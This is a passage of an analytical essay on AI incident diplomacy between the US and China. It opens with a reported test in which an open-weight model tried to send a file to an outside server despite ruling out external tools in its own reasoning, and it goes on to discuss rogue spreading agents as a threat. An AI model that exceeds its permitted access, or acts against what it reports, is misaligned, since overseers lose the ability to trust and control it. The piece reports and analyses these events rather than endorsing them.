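In the third case, the Canadian company Cohere reported on 26 October that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model from Alibaba, had tried to send a file to an Alibaba server in Beijing during a security test. Cohere had asked it to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model had ruled out using external tools in its written reasoning, but tried to send the file anyway. The test environment blocked the attempt, and there was no damage or break-in. Such behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, according to CNA's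 *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*, but there could still be up to 100 attempts a week on a service handling ten million weekly actions.

Cohere could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. Outside researchers favoured training as the explanation, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*. Alibaba probably trained the model on thousands of practice tasks, and if those tasks routinely saved files to the company's servers, the model would have learned to do the same. Espionage is also an odd explanation because the file contained only placeholder text. Critics also said Cohere had steered the model in follow-up tests by giving it the start of a network command to complete. Cohere then published its raw records.

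Cohere competes with Qwen and markets itself to governments as a "sovereign" supplier, so it gains if they distrust Chinese models. Its report was careful about intent, but it reached Washington days after the Department of Homeland Security had ordered civilian agencies to remove products from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. Within a month, Senators Cantwell and Rounds cited the test in a letter about threats to the country. If an agent running on Qwen really did spread, people in Washington would already be inclined to blame China.

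### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two countries that most need a way to discuss such an incident, have begun to build one. During President Xi's visit to Washington in September, they agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold regular talks on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which differ mainly in the White House's use of "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. The first talks had taken place a few days earlier as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

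The September statements did not specify what counts as an incident or who answers the call. 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, listed questions for the next round of talks in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, such as which events each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't. On 10 November, the American negotiator, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, still described the channel as something the two countries were establishing (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

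Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, and Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Officials were due to hold the promised November exchange on the 27th, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). It is unclear whether they did, and neither government appears to have announced a working channel by early December.

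A channel between governments would be most valuable in the first hours of an outbreak. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, asked how either government could assure the other that AI agents in its infrastructure were not a deliberate attack. A phone call alone would do little. Suppose American AI agents break into a Chinese power company, and Chinese officials think an accident and an attack equally likely. Washington then calls to say the break-in was an accident. If Washington would make that call after 90% of accidents, but also after 60% of attacks to disguise them, the officials should raise the chance of an accident only from 50% to 60%.

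Suppose Washington would also hand over the means to shut the agents down after 90% of accidents but only 10% of attacks. If it does, the chance of an accident rises to 90%. In a true outbreak, however, nobody could shut all the agents down, so Washington would need to offer something else that an attacker would hate to give up, such as the developer's logs or details of the flaws the agents were exploiting. Officials could agree on a list of such evidence in advance, which might matter more than the telephone line.

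Cooperation also requires governments to answer each other's calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China refused the American defence secretary's request to speak to his counterpart.

Neither government intends the channel to slow AI development. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026) suggests that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would move the talks from warning to prevention, a step that took governments eight years after Chernobyl.

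The United Nations is a less promising place to respond to an outbreak. On 23 September Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the Security Council, the only UN body that can impose binding sanctions, on the dangers of AI. But most of the leading AI developers are based in the United States or China, and either government could veto a resolution that blamed its own companies.

### A shared enemy or a convenient accusation

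Countries might cooperate against an outbreak with no operator, because it would serve no nation's interests and each infected country would benefit from the others' clean-up. Defenders cooperated in roughly this way against the Conficker worm, which the managers of more than 100 national domains, including China's, helped to block within three weeks. Few of those managers had to take a political position, and nobody asked them to accept blame.

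But a government behind an attack would also claim that nobody was in control. Its rivals would know this, and many officials would find it more useful to accuse someone than to admit they were uncertain. As after NotPetya, an accusation would let them punish someone at little cost to their own industries. It would also excuse their failure to secure old equipment. The country where the model was developed would often be a suspect. If an American launched an agent that ran on Qwen, Washington could blame China for publishing the model, Beijing could blame the United States for the person who used it, and neither would have to back down because both would be partly right.

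In an interview on 20 November, Bessent both praised the agreement on human control and said that American companies needed to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened its limits on Chinese access to chips, and Beijing had objected.

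Countries would probably both cooperate and accuse one another, as they did over COVID-19, when scientists shared genetic data while their governments argued about where the virus came from. Emergency response teams could exchange samples of the rogue AI within days, since they need no treaty for that. An agreement to report outbreaks is plausible within a year if the harm is widespread and a developer admits its role. A joint limit on training or releasing capable models is much less likely, because rival countries would suspect each other of using the outbreak to catch up or stay ahead.

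Cooperation could depend heavily on whether technical teams agree on the facts before politicians assign blame. Politicians would have less freedom to choose whom to blame if those teams had already agreed on where the first copies ran and which model they used. But if a minister publicly blamed a rival country on the second day, engineers in both countries might need permission to keep talking.
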